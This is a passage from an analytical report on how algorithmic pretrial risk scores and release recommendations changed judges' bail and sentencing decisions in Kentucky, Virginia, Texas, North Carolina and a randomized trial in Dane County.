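People with no points on the checklist are very different from people with 14 or more, and other changes in 2011 might have affected the two groups differently. Albright therefore looked at the cutoff itself. After the law, the rate of release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cutoff than just above it. The recommendation can't explain that whole gap, because defendants just below the cutoff also had the milder label of "moderate risk," and around 40% of them had a felony conviction, compared with 60% of those just above it.

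Both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation. Among people with a risk score of 14, judges released 16% without money bail, so the effect is an increase of about 40%.

The estimates for these marginal defendants are less certain than those for the whole group. Albright had less than three months of cases from before the law, and high scores were rare in them, with only 22 defendants scoring 18. Both methods show more leniency near the cutoff because of the recommendation, but the size of the effect differs. For defendants with a score of 13, the broader method gives a rise of 10.1 percentage points from a base of 18%.

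### Separating the recommendation from the score

The subtraction removes the effect of the "moderate" label only if judges heard the risk level equally often before and after the law. They probably didn't, because the level was optional before June 2011. If some judges heard it for the first time after the law, part of the 6.2 points would come from the score.

Albright estimates how often judges had been hearing the risk level before the law by comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff between low and moderate risk. Both groups got the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so any gap between them should reflect the label. The gap was 9.9 points after the law and 7.9 before it. The ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 suggests that judges considered the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law required them to.

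She then removes the part of the 6.2 points that could come from the other 20% of cases:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the "moderate" label

The label's effect at the upper cutoff is unknown, but it has an upper limit. Before the law, the gap there was 6.5 points, and judges heard the label in only 80% of cases. If the label caused the whole gap, its full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1 points, and the recommendation's effect would be 4.6 points. If the label had no effect, the recommendation's effect would be the full 6.2 points. Dividing these two estimates of the recommendation's effect by the base rate of 16% gives roughly the 30% to 40% increase that Albright reports in the April 2025 version of her paper.

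The lower end of the 30% to 40% range depends heavily on the 80% estimate. If judges had been hearing the risk level in only half of cases, the same calculation would allow a label effect of 13 points and a recommendation effect of about zero. The 80% comes from the same few months of earlier cases, and the two-point difference behind it isn't statistically significant. The range is also too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 80%, the 6.2 points and the 6.5 points.

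Another test in the paper doesn't rely on the 80% figure. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no points on the checklist, about 7% of cases. A judge would know these people were low risk without the label. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and the recommendation raised that by around 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that the recommendation has an effect of its own, at least in the easiest cases. It is weaker evidence about people near the cutoff, whose risk is much harder to judge.

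The headline figure has changed as Albright has revised the paper. The March 2024 version reported a 50% increase for marginal cases, and a working paper from the same year reported 40%. In January 2025, McKay reported 50% for defendants just below the cutoff, based on a September 2024 version. In the April 2025 version, 50% is the increase for the whole low-risk and moderate-risk group, before adjusting for judges who hadn't been hearing the risk level. In December 2025, Albright listed the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, so the figure could change again.

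The increase of 30% to 40% was small in absolute terms. In 100 cases near the cutoff, the recommendation led to about five or six more releases without money bail. Judges still set money bail or ordered detention for about 70% of these defendants, although the law recommended releasing them without money bail.

The risk score also influenced judges separately from the recommendation. The 9.9-point gap between the highest-scoring low-risk defendants and the lowest-scoring moderate-risk defendants appeared after the law, when both groups had the same recommendation. If the groups were otherwise alike, the label "low" instead of "moderate" made judges about 10 points more likely to grant release without money bail.

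### Why judges responded to the recommendation

Even if judges already knew the risk level, Albright argues, adding a recommendation could change their decisions by protecting them from blame. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge keeps someone in jail who would have done neither. A judge who worries about her reputation will therefore tend to be strict. After June 2011, a judge who released a moderate-risk defendant could say that the legislature had recommended it.

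Her model compares the expected cost of each decision to the judge. The judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and that money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail. She would lose 10 units of reputation for a visible mistake and 3 for detaining him. Her expected loss is 2 units if she releases him and 1.5 if she sets money bail, so she sets money bail. If the recommendation reduces the loss from a visible mistake to 7 units, her expected loss from release falls to 1.4 and she releases him, even though she still estimates his risk at 20%.

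Albright tests the blame theory against the theory that a recommendation only gives judges information. From a recommendation of release, a judge can learn that the defendant is at low or moderate risk. If the judge already knew that, the information-only theory predicts no change, while the blame theory predicts more leniency below the cutoff and no change above it. The results fit the blame theory much better.

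However, the recommendation may have given judges more information than Albright's model allows for. The label "moderate" gives no probability, so a judge who had assumed that moderate-risk people were fairly dangerous might have learned from the new law that the legislature considered most of them safe to release. She would then have become more lenient because she now thought the risk was lower. This explanation is less convincing for misdemeanor defendants with no points, because judges had little to learn about them, but it remains possible for defendants near the cutoff.

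It is even harder to rule out that some judges changed their decisions simply because they thought the law required it. The statute says that a court "shall order" release for people at low risk, and obeying it would also raise leniency below the cutoff and leave it unchanged above. Judges overrode the recommendation too often for all of them to have felt bound by it, but some might have felt bound, or judges might have followed the statute when they had no strong view of the case.

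Having to give a reason could also have had an effect. It took only a few words, but a judge who was nearly indifferent between the two options might have preferred not to bother. This could explain a change in marginal cases even if judges did not fear blame.

Albright describes her direct evidence about blame as anecdotal. She cites reports that New York City judges often said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Those judges may have been deflecting blame, or they may just have been describing the law. In her more specific example, from Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The case suggests that going against an assessment can increase the blame for a lenient decision, but it doesn't show how much following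 a lenient assessment protects a judge.

Habit can't explain why decisions changed so quickly in June 2011, but it may help explain why the change faded. Judges may have made an effort to follow the new law at first and then drifted back to their usual bail amounts. The fading that Stevenson found is harder to explain with the blame theory, because the statute was still in force in 2016 and judges could still have pointed to the legislature when something went wrong. If protection from blame caused the initial rise, that protection must have become less valuable to judges, perhaps because the law was no longer news or because people blamed them anyway.

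Comparing judges who were about to face an election with judges who had years left in office could separate these explanations. If recommendations work by reducing blame, they should have more influence on judges close to an election, who have more to lose from being blamed. If judges follow recommendations to obey the statute or to avoid the effort of giving a reason, the timing of an election should make little difference.

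Studies in other settings support the idea that recommendations influence decisions, but they don't show why. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied mistakes that officials made in calculating the sentences recommended under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected the sentences judges imposed. She also cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk assessment. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to removing the recommendations alone.

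### Recommendations as defaults

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a more general theory of why advice can change a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. They treat the recommendation as a default, and assume that a person suffers more from a mistake made while going against it than from the same mistake made while following it. The additional loss might come from an audit or public criticism. It might also be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly when they compare it with what the recommended action would have led to.

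In the bail version of the model, a judge can make two mistakes. She can detain someone who would have behaved well, which does harm *a*, or release someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime, which does harm *b*. Without a recommendation, she should release anyone whose chance of misconduct is no higher than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If wrongly releasing someone is four times as bad as wrongly detaining someone, the cutoff is 20%.

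A recommendation moves that threshold. Let *x* be the extra loss from wrongly detaining someone when the recommendation was to release them, and *y* the extra loss from wrongly releasing someone when the recommendation was to detain them. The last column uses invented values, with *b* set to 4 and the others to 1.

| Recommendation | Highest risk at which the judge releases | With invented values |
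| --- | --- | --- |
| None | *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) | 20% |
| Release | (*a* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *x*) | 33% |
| Detain | *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *y*) | 17% |

A judge would keep a defendant with a 25% risk in jail without a recommendation but free him if release were recommended, even though the judge's estimate of his risk was the same. In practice, a recommendation can also change that estimate, and the model allows for both effects.

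In Albright's model, following a lenient recommendation reduces the judge's penalty for a bad release, while in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, going against a lenient recommendation increases the penalty for a needless detention. Both make release more attractive, but Albright's version seems more realistic for bail. Nobody can show that a particular person in jail would have attended court, so a judge is unlikely to be criticized for detaining someone needlessly. McLaughlin and Spiess's version would therefore require the judge herself to feel worse about a detention she suspects was unnecessary.

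McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people make worse decisions when they treat recommendations as defaults, because they follow the advice even when they have good information against it. A judge might learn something reassuring about a defendant on the call and still follow a recommendation to detain, for fear of being wrong. They suggest giving a recommendation less often when going against it has especially serious consequences, and giving none when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. Kentucky gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants, but the law based this on the level of risk rather than the certainty of the prediction.

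Their basic model assumes that the judge and the designer of the tool agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Kentucky's legislature and its judges apparently didn't, since the law recommended release without money bail far more often than judges had been granting it. If judges were too strict because they feared blame, a recommendation that made them more lenient could have offset that distortion by introducing an opposite one. But it could also have led them to release people they had good reason to worry about. The rise in missed court dates and new arrests that Stevenson found fits either possibility, because it doesn't show which defendants the judges would otherwise have detained.

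## What changed when Virginia, Texas and North Carolina introduced risk scores

Kentucky's legislature wrote its bail recommendation into law, but in Virginia a pretrial officer makes the recommendation. Until 2013, officers had no set way to turn a defendant's risk score into a recommendation. In *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*, Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015) evaluated the Praxis, a table that gave officers a set way to do this. Virginia judges also get risk scores at sentencing, but those come from a different tool and are used for a different decision, so the two sets of findings need to stay separate.

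### Virginia's table for bail recommendations

Virginia already scored defendants with the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI). The version in use in 2013 had eight factors, including pending charges, criminal history and drug abuse. Two or more missed court dates added two points and each of the other factors added one, so totals ran from 0 to 9. The state grouped the totals into five risk levels. Among supervised defendants, 4.6% of those at the lowest level missed court, had a new arrest or broke a condition of release, compared with 24.5% of those at the highest.

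The Praxis combined the risk level with one of eight charge categories. For low-risk defendants, it recommended release on recognizance (ROR) or an unsecured bond whatever the charge. For average-risk defendants, it did the same unless the charge was violent or involved a firearm. For high-risk defendants, it recommended release in only three categories: traffic offences other than drunk driving, nonviolent misdemeanors, and theft or fraud.

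Danner and colleagues randomly assigned all 29 of Virginia's pretrial agencies to four groups. One group learned to use the Praxis, another learned a set of supervision techniques, a third learned both and the last neither. The researchers compared the two groups that had the Praxis with the two that didn't, over a year of cases starting in July 2013. Every agency kept using the VPRAI, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the Praxis table and its training to an existing score.

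Officers at agencies using the Praxis recommended release for 37.6% of defendants, compared with 23.9% at the other agencies. Judges who heard from Praxis agencies released 14.5% of defendants at the first appearance without requiring money up front. That rate was 63% higher than the 8.9% released by judges who heard from the other agencies.

The evaluation's figure of 1.9 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that the release rate nearly doubled. The evaluation nevertheless describes the difference as judges releasing people "1.9 times more often", and *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018), a state presentation, repeats the phrase. The odds of release are the chance of release divided by the chance of no release, or 14.5 ÷ 85.5 at the Praxis agencies and 8.9 ÷ 91.1 at the others. The odds at the Praxis agencies were about 1.7 times those at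 the others, and 1.9 times after adjusting for risk level, charge, race, sex and age.

Officers in Virginia also departed from recommendations. They followed the Praxis table in 80% of cases. In 19% they advised against release when the table recommended it, and in fewer than 1% they did the reverse. A judge could therefore agree with the officer but not the table, or the other way round.

The next table shows how judges responded to officers' recommendations across both sets of agencies. "Released" means released at the first appearance, on recognizance or an unsecured bond. The judges' totals and the two counts of disagreement (5,529 and 695) come from Danner and colleagues, and the other figures follow from these by addition and subtraction.

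| | Judge released | Judge did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer recommended release | 2,289 | 5,529 | 7,818 |
| Officer did not | 695 | 17,929 | 18,624 |
| Total | 2,984 | 23,458 | 26,442 |

Judges and officers agreed in 76% of cases, but they would have agreed in 66% if judges had released the same number of people at random. In most of the cases where they agreed, neither wanted to release the person. Judges granted release in 29% of cases where an officer recommended it and in 4% of cases where the officer did not.

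### How much of the rise came from the recommendations

Because agencies were randomly assigned to use the Praxis, comparing them gives a rough measure of how much judges relied on officers' recommendations. Officers who used the Praxis recommended release 13.7 percentage points more often than other officers, and the judges they advised released people 5.6 points more often. There were about four additional releases for every ten additional release recommendations.

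The table of decisions implies a smaller response. People recommended for release were about 25 percentage points more likely to be released than people who were not, so ten more recommendations should produce two or three more releases. This estimate is probably too high, because officers tend to recommend release for people whom judges would have released anyway.

The recommendations may explain only part of the rise. When Danner and colleagues compared cases with the same officer recommendation, the odds of release were still about 36% higher at the Praxis agencies. One possible reason is training, which the project gave to others in the local justice system as well as to pretrial staff. Another is that the Praxis group happened to contain more lenient courts, since random assignment is less likely to balance the groups with 29 agencies than with thousands. The regressions also don't adjust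 for differences between agencies, so they overstate how certain the results are.

Missing data also make the size of the effect less certain. The researchers had judges' decisions for 91% of cases at the Praxis agencies but only 74% at the others. The two groups would have had the same release rate if judges had released about 31% of people in the missing cases at the non-Praxis agencies. That is more than three times the rate in the recorded cases there, so missing data probably don't account for the whole effect.

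The evaluation also can't show how many people the Praxis kept out of jail, because anyone given a secured bond counted as not released, even if it was paid the same day.

Defendants under supervision at the Praxis agencies had about 20% lower odds of missing court and of a new arrest. But the Praxis also set how closely officers supervised each person and changed which people judges released. The lower odds could come from better supervision or a different mix of defendants, so they aren't evidence that judges made better choices about whom to release.

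Virginia has since revised both the score and the table. The 2016 version described by Rose has six risk levels and recommends detention for everyone at the highest level, whatever the charge. The state also planned for overrides, so the cells that recommend detention include a level of supervision in case the judge orders supervision instead.

The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025) counts 42,270 pretrial investigations in the year to June 2025. Most used the VPRAI, but three agencies have been trying the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) instead since the spring of 2024. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026), approved in April, requires officers to conduct a risk assessment and keep giving courts recommendations. The 2013 experiment still offers evidence about adding a recommendation to a score, though the table it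 tested is out of date.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia adopted a separate risk tool for sentencing in 2002. The state had begun requiring people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and legislators worried about overcrowding. They asked the sentencing commission for a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail.

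The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend prison or jail. People with a violent conviction are ineligible. Diversion means that someone facing jail stays in the community, while someone facing prison can get probation, another community sanction or a shorter stay in jail.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared sentences before and after Virginia adopted the tool. If judges had followed every recommendation, the diversion rate among eligible offenders would have risen by up to 25%. Instead it went from 34% to 33%, and the share sent to prison or jail went from 81% to 82%. The diversion and incarceration rates add up to more than 100% because diversion can include jail, and about 15 of every 100 eligible offenders were both diverted and locked up.

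The flat diversion rate doesn't prove that judges ignored the tool. If they had diverted five more low-risk people and five fewer higher-risk people, the total would have stayed the same while ten people got a different sentence. A before-and-after comparison could also miss an effect if judges were becoming harsher for other reasons at the same time.

If judges had made such swaps, diverting safer people and locking up riskier ones, reoffending should have fallen. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, summarise a 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac that found no effect on reoffending, so any swaps apparently did little for public safety. The working paper also found that the tool hadn't increased racial disparities in sentencing overall, but that disparities were larger in the districts where judges relied on it more. Using the score could have caused this, or those districts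 could have differed for other reasons.

Among the judges Stevenson and Doleac studied, the strictest diverted around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Even after the statewide tool had labelled someone low risk, their chance of avoiding prison could therefore depend heavily on the judge.

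Garrett and Monahan found similar results for 2016, 14 years after Virginia adopted the tool. Of the offenders who qualified for assessment that year, 46% scored as low risk. Judges gave 42% of those low-risk offenders an alternative sentence and sent the other 58% to prison or jail, as the guidelines suggested. Judicial circuits differed widely, as did individual judges.

Garrett and Monahan also surveyed Virginia judges. A strong majority agreed that sentencing for eligible offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account, so opposition to considering risk isn't the main reason for the low rate of diversion. But a sizable minority were very uncomfortable with the goals and use of the tool. One judge reported paying the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Others didn't fully understand that the tool was available, which Garrett and Monahan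 attributed to an almost complete lack of training.

A strong majority also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge who accepts that someone is low risk may still see no point in diverting them if the local treatment programme is full. But Stevenson and Doleac point out that diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties, where one would expect more programmes. A shortage of alternatives probably explains only some of the refusals, and the two studies don't show how many.

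None of these are bail decisions. A sentencing judge may think that a convicted person who is unlikely to reoffend still deserves prison, but a bail judge has no such reason to detain someone, because the defendant hasn't been convicted of the charge. Since a sentencing judge may accept the score and still refuse to divert a low-risk offender, the 42% figure can't be used to estimate how often bail judges would follow a recommendation.

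The differences between judges are more likely to carry over to bail decisions, since they also appear in those decisions in New York and Kentucky. The effect of local services is also more likely to carry over, because a judge who would release someone under supervision needs an agency with staff to supervise them.

### A sudden change in Travis County, Texas

Travis County, Texas, a county of about 1.2 million people, had no research-based risk score for bail until January 14, 2013. From that day, pretrial officers scored nearly everyone booked into the jail. Because scoring started suddenly, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, could compare people booked just before and just after the change.

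The tool was the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial form. It uses age at arrest, missed court dates, previous time in jail, employment, housing stability and drug use to place a defendant at low, moderate or high risk. Officers often added a recommendation, which they passed to the judge if it favoured release. The judge could grant a bond with no payment, set a financial bond or refuse bond.

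Sloan and colleagues fitted one trend to bookings before the start date and another to bookings after it, then measured the gap between the two trends on that date. Someone arrested on January 13 should be much like someone arrested on January 15, apart from the score. The county hadn't publicised the date, so people had little chance to time an offence around it. The number of bookings didn't jump at the start date. Of 21 checks on defendants' characteristics and the kinds of cases, only two showed a statistically significant change, and both changes were close to zero.

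The policy raised release without payment by about three to five percentage points, from roughly 63%. It also cut pretrial detention, defined as more than two days in jail, by about three points, from roughly 35%. These figures cover everyone booked after the change, including the roughly 20% without a recorded score. If the policy affected only people with scores, it raised their rate of release without payment by about four to six points.

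To check how often a jump of this size would happen by chance, Sloan and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the policy had begun on each of hundreds of earlier dates. About 2% of these false start dates produced an increase in release without payment at least as large as the real one, and about 4% produced a fall in detention at least as large. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the evidence for the fall in detention is weaker. The county's records lacked the bond decision for about 11% of defendants, but the gaps weren't noticeably more common before or after the start date.

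The effects were two to three times larger for poor defendants than for others, as one would expect, because people with money could often pay to leave jail under the old system. But the difference in effects wasn't statistically significant, so the true difference could be smaller.

New arrests for violent offences before trial didn't rise. New arrests for other offences may have risen by about one percentage point, but only some of the estimates were statistically significant even by a loose standard. Sloan and colleagues didn't measure missed court dates, one of the two outcomes the tool was built to predict, so their study can't show whether the additional releases led to more of them.

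The effect on bond decisions lasted about two months. Sloan and colleagues call their evidence on timing suggestive, because comparing bookings before and after a single date can show a jump but not why it later disappears. They note that judges and pretrial staff were trained on the tool around its launch. Judges may have paid close attention to the scores at first and then stopped. If so, the jump reflected both the newness of the score and the recent training, and a court that introduced the tool without training might see a smaller effect.

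Texas judges' support for risk assessment may not have made them much more likely to follow recommendations. Sloan and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 70% of the state's pretrial judges supported adopting risk assessment or at least didn't oppose it. But in a lawsuit over the cash bail system in Harris County, which includes Houston, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to Garrett and Monahan.

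### Mecklenburg County, North Carolina

Mecklenburg County, one of the first places to adopt the PSA, began using it in 2014 in place of another risk assessment and changed other pretrial policies at the same time. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the research organisation MDRC estimated what would have happened without these changes and compared that with what actually happened.

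Courts used less money bail after the changes and released more people on a written promise or an unsecured bond. Fewer people stayed in jail than the researchers would have expected without the changes. Release conditions also matched defendants' risk levels more closely. Guilty pleas and convictions fell, perhaps because people already out of jail had less reason to plead guilty to go home.

MDRC found no evidence that missed court dates or new charges increased, even though a larger share of defendants faced felony charges than before. It also found no effect on racial disparities, although Black defendants were more likely than others to score as high risk.

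MDRC found that most of the change in release conditions happened at a step before staff had completed the PSA report, so nobody could have relied on it. MDRC concludes that the information in the PSA could have had at most a small effect on how judges set release conditions.

Something else in the reforms must have caused most of the change. Officials who knew that the county wanted less money bail may have changed their practice at the earlier step without needing a score for each defendant. If so, the PSA was useful as part of a campaign to reduce money bail, even if the report itself rarely changed a decision. Another county could then adopt the tool without changing its earlier procedures and see little effect.

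### Why the results differ

These studies measured different changes in places that started from different points.

| | What was new | How researchers measured it | Release without payment | What else was going on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia, bail | A table added to an existing score | Randomly assigned agencies | 14.5% with the table, 8.9% without | Training, and decisions missing from the data |
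| Travis County | The county's first research-based score, often with a recommendation | Bookings just before and after the start | Up 3 to 5 points, from about 63% | Training at the launch |
| Mecklenburg County | The PSA in place of an older tool | Estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Up | Other policy changes, mostly felt before the PSA report |

Wider research is also mixed. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* cites rigorous studies in which pretrial tools reduced the use of bail and detention, but notes that they don't always do so. One study it cites, *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes* (Lowder, 2021), compared risk assessment with usual practice at several sites. The way risk assessment reports present their results could explain some of the variation, since research in other settings has found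 that presentation affects professionals' decisions.

A tool can only change decisions that would otherwise have gone the other way, so its effect depends on what judges were already doing. In Travis County, judges were already releasing most people without payment, so many recommendations for release would have matched what they were about to do. Virginia judges were releasing fewer than one in ten that way, which left far more room for change, but the Praxis changed only about six decisions in every hundred. Most of the gap between what officers recommended and what judges did remained.

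The measured effect also depends on how long researchers track it. Sloan and colleagues measured the jump at the launch, when attention was probably at its highest. The Virginia figures average a year, so they could reflect a steady effect of five or six points or a larger one that had begun to fade. Kentucky's effect faded, but over years rather than months. A court that evaluates its tool a few weeks after training should expect a better result than it will get later.

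Stevenson and Doleac put more weight on judges' incentives. Voters elect trial judges in Kentucky, and the legislature appoints them in Virginia. Judges in both states need another term to keep their jobs, so they have reason to fear blame for a bad release. In New Jersey, the governor appoints judges, and two governors in a row championed criminal justice reform. The state's jail population fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment.

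New Jersey is weak evidence for that account, though. It introduced risk assessment as one part of a comprehensive bail reform, and the other parts could have reduced the jail population regardless of who appointed the judges. The studies of Travis and Mecklenburg counties can't show whether the account is right either, because neither compared judges who faced different political pressures.

All three pretrial studies also measure the combined effect of more than one change. In Virginia the table came with training, in Travis County the score came with training and often a recommendation, and in Mecklenburg County the PSA came with new policies. None of the studies can isolate the effect of giving judges the report, which is why the trial in Dane County withheld it in a random half of cases.

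## What changed when Dane County showed the score in a random half of cases

Court staff in Dane County calculated a PSA for every defendant in the A2J Lab's trial but brought the printout to the hearing in only a random half of the cases. The two groups were otherwise alike, so consistent differences in the commissioner's decisions between them should come from the printout.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the Dane County experiment as the first randomized trial in a real court of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. They name two experiments with bail guidelines as forerunners, the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s and a later one in Philadelphia.

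### What random disclosure measures

Staff produced a recommendation even when they withheld it from the commissioner, so researchers can measure how often his decisions matched recommendations he never saw. He based those decisions on the charges, the police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments. Subtracting that rate of agreement from the rate in cases where he had the printout gives the change the printout caused.

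The result can understate how many decisions changed, because a printout can also move a commissioner away from its recommendation. The Dane County printout listed the missed court dates and convictions behind the scores. A commissioner who was about to order a signature bond, as recommended, might notice two recent missed dates on the page and set cash bail instead. So

change in agreement = share of decisions moved to the recommendation − share moved away from it

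If the printout led judges to switch to the recommendation in eight cases out of 100 and away from it in two, agreement would rise by six percentage points, even though ten decisions had changed. The calculation also leaves out changes in the amount of cash bail, since $5,000 and $500 both count as cash.

### How the trial worked

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years. Only even-numbered cases got a printout of the score. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't time a filing to get a printout or avoid one. The software blocked staff from printing reports in odd-numbered cases. Everyone at the hearing could see the case number, which made mistakes easy to catch.

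Greiner and colleagues counted 1,131 hearings in each group in the first year. Felonies made up 70% of each group, and the defendants' age, race, sex and PSA scores were nearly the same across the two groups. The county had expected more hearings, so it agreed to extend the trial by six months.

The commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender each got a copy of the printout. The commissioner often asked the lawyers to refer to it or to explain why they disagreed with it, and he usually mentioned it when he announced his decision. If nobody brought it up, a staff member often did. Unlike a judge in New York, the commissioner could hardly have overlooked the recommendation.

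One commissioner, Jason Hanson, oversaw the vast majority of first appearances, according to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017). He told Greiner and colleagues how he read the printout. He began with the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, then checked for a pending case, then looked at the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the violence flag. He also gave the recommendation less weight than the scores, because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence.

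Hanson liked the PSA and believed it improved his decisions. In December 2019, before the researchers had results to share, they asked what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail, and he answered, "I'd be astonished."

### Agreement with and without the printout

The agreement rates come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The analysis covers only the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, and leaves out other conditions such as drug testing. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

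| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA system recommended a signature bond | 64% | 65% |
| Commissioner ordered a signature bond | 75% | 74% |
| Followed recommendations for a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Followed recommendations for cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| **Agreement rate** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 57% | 57% |

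Showing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true increase is probably between two and ten points.

The commissioner followed three recommendations in four in cases with a printout, but most of that agreement would have existed without it. The printout removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. An evaluator who saw only the cases with a printout might credit the tool with far more influence than it had. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the commissioner went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, which fits the cases where staff withheld the printout.

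The high agreement without a printout isn't surprising. The commissioner could look up a defendant's earlier Wisconsin cases on the computer in front of him, and Hanson said the PSA used most of the facts he already considered important.

In both groups, about 70% of the commissioner's departures were more lenient than the recommendation. He was more likely to order a signature bond when the tool recommended cash than to order cash when it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the printout reduced both kinds of departure, although neither reduction can be measured precisely on its own.

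### Why the average decision barely changed

Imai, Jiang and colleagues studied a slightly earlier version of the same data and concluded that the PSA had "little overall impact on the judge's decisions". They compared how often the commissioner made each type of decision. He ordered signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and 705 of the 948 cases with one, and set cash bail above $1,000 in 106 and 113 cases, respectively.

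Their conclusion is compatible with a rise in agreement. When the commissioner saw the printout, he ordered cash bail more often where it recommended cash and less often where it recommended a signature bond. These opposite changes cancelled out in the average.

The cancelling is visible in the first-year results by score. Greiner and colleagues found that people with a new-arrest score of 2 got signature bonds more often when the commissioner had the printout, and people with scores of 4, 5 or 6 got them less often. Signature bonds also became less common at the two highest scores for missing court. The researchers made about 40 such comparisons, so chance could explain a few of the differences, but it's unlikely to explain why the differences line up so well with the scores.

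Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern over the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final report. They give the figures for people with a new-arrest score of 5.

| New-arrest score of 5 | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
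| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

At this score, the printout mainly increased the number of people who had to pay a small sum to get out. The 13-point fall in signature bonds comes from near the top of the scale, where the printout indicated high risk, so it doesn't measure the effect on a typical defendant.

The Dane County trial tested the whole printout at once, so it isn't clear which part changed the commissioner's decisions. In the first year, people with the violence flag got fewer signature bonds when he had the printout, although Hanson said he paid the flag little attention. Greiner and colleagues suggest that he may have been reacting to the criminal history, which the printout set out more clearly than his other sources did. In Kentucky, Albright could separate the effects of the recommendation and the risk level.

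Imai, Jiang and colleagues also looked at whether the printout affected decisions about men and women differently. Among women, 79% received a signature bond without the printout and 84% with it. Among men, the figures were 74% and 72%. They call the evidence suggestive. It is weak, because only 400 of the defendants were women and a five-point gap could easily arise by chance. They found no clear racial difference in the printout's effect.

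Greiner and colleagues put more weight on another first-year result, that cash bail amounts varied much less in cases with a printout. They concluded that the PSA made bail more uniform. But more than half of the defendants had to pay nothing, while the largest bail was $1 million. If that case was in the group without a printout, moving it to the other group would erase the difference in variance. Their statistical test is also unreliable when a few values are so extreme.

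### New arrests, missed court dates and time in jail

Griffin and colleagues found that 28% of people were arrested again before their case ended when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 27% when he didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The printout also didn't significantly change arrests for violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

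The summary's conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes is too strong. At the first year's pace, there would be about 5,700 hearings in 30 months, which would give the difference in new arrests a margin of error of a little over two percentage points either way. The results would then be compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about three. They are evidence against the large improvements some officials had hoped for.

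The interim results were even less certain. After a year, the estimated effect on time in jail ranged from about ten fewer days per case to three more. The lack of a significant effect in the 2020 report was therefore weak evidence that the printout made no difference, and the 2024 summary is a better guide.

Griffin and colleagues also say that the PSA caused no harm. That holds for the outcomes they measured, but having to pay for release is itself a burden. Of every 100 people with a new-arrest score of 5, about 13 more faced cash bail because of the printout. If the money didn't make them more likely to behave well, that burden had no benefit. People with low scores benefited because more of them avoided cash bail.

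### Why later events did not change

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect, and call both their best guess. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail itself may also have done little to prevent misconduct, so better bail decisions couldn't have prevented much.

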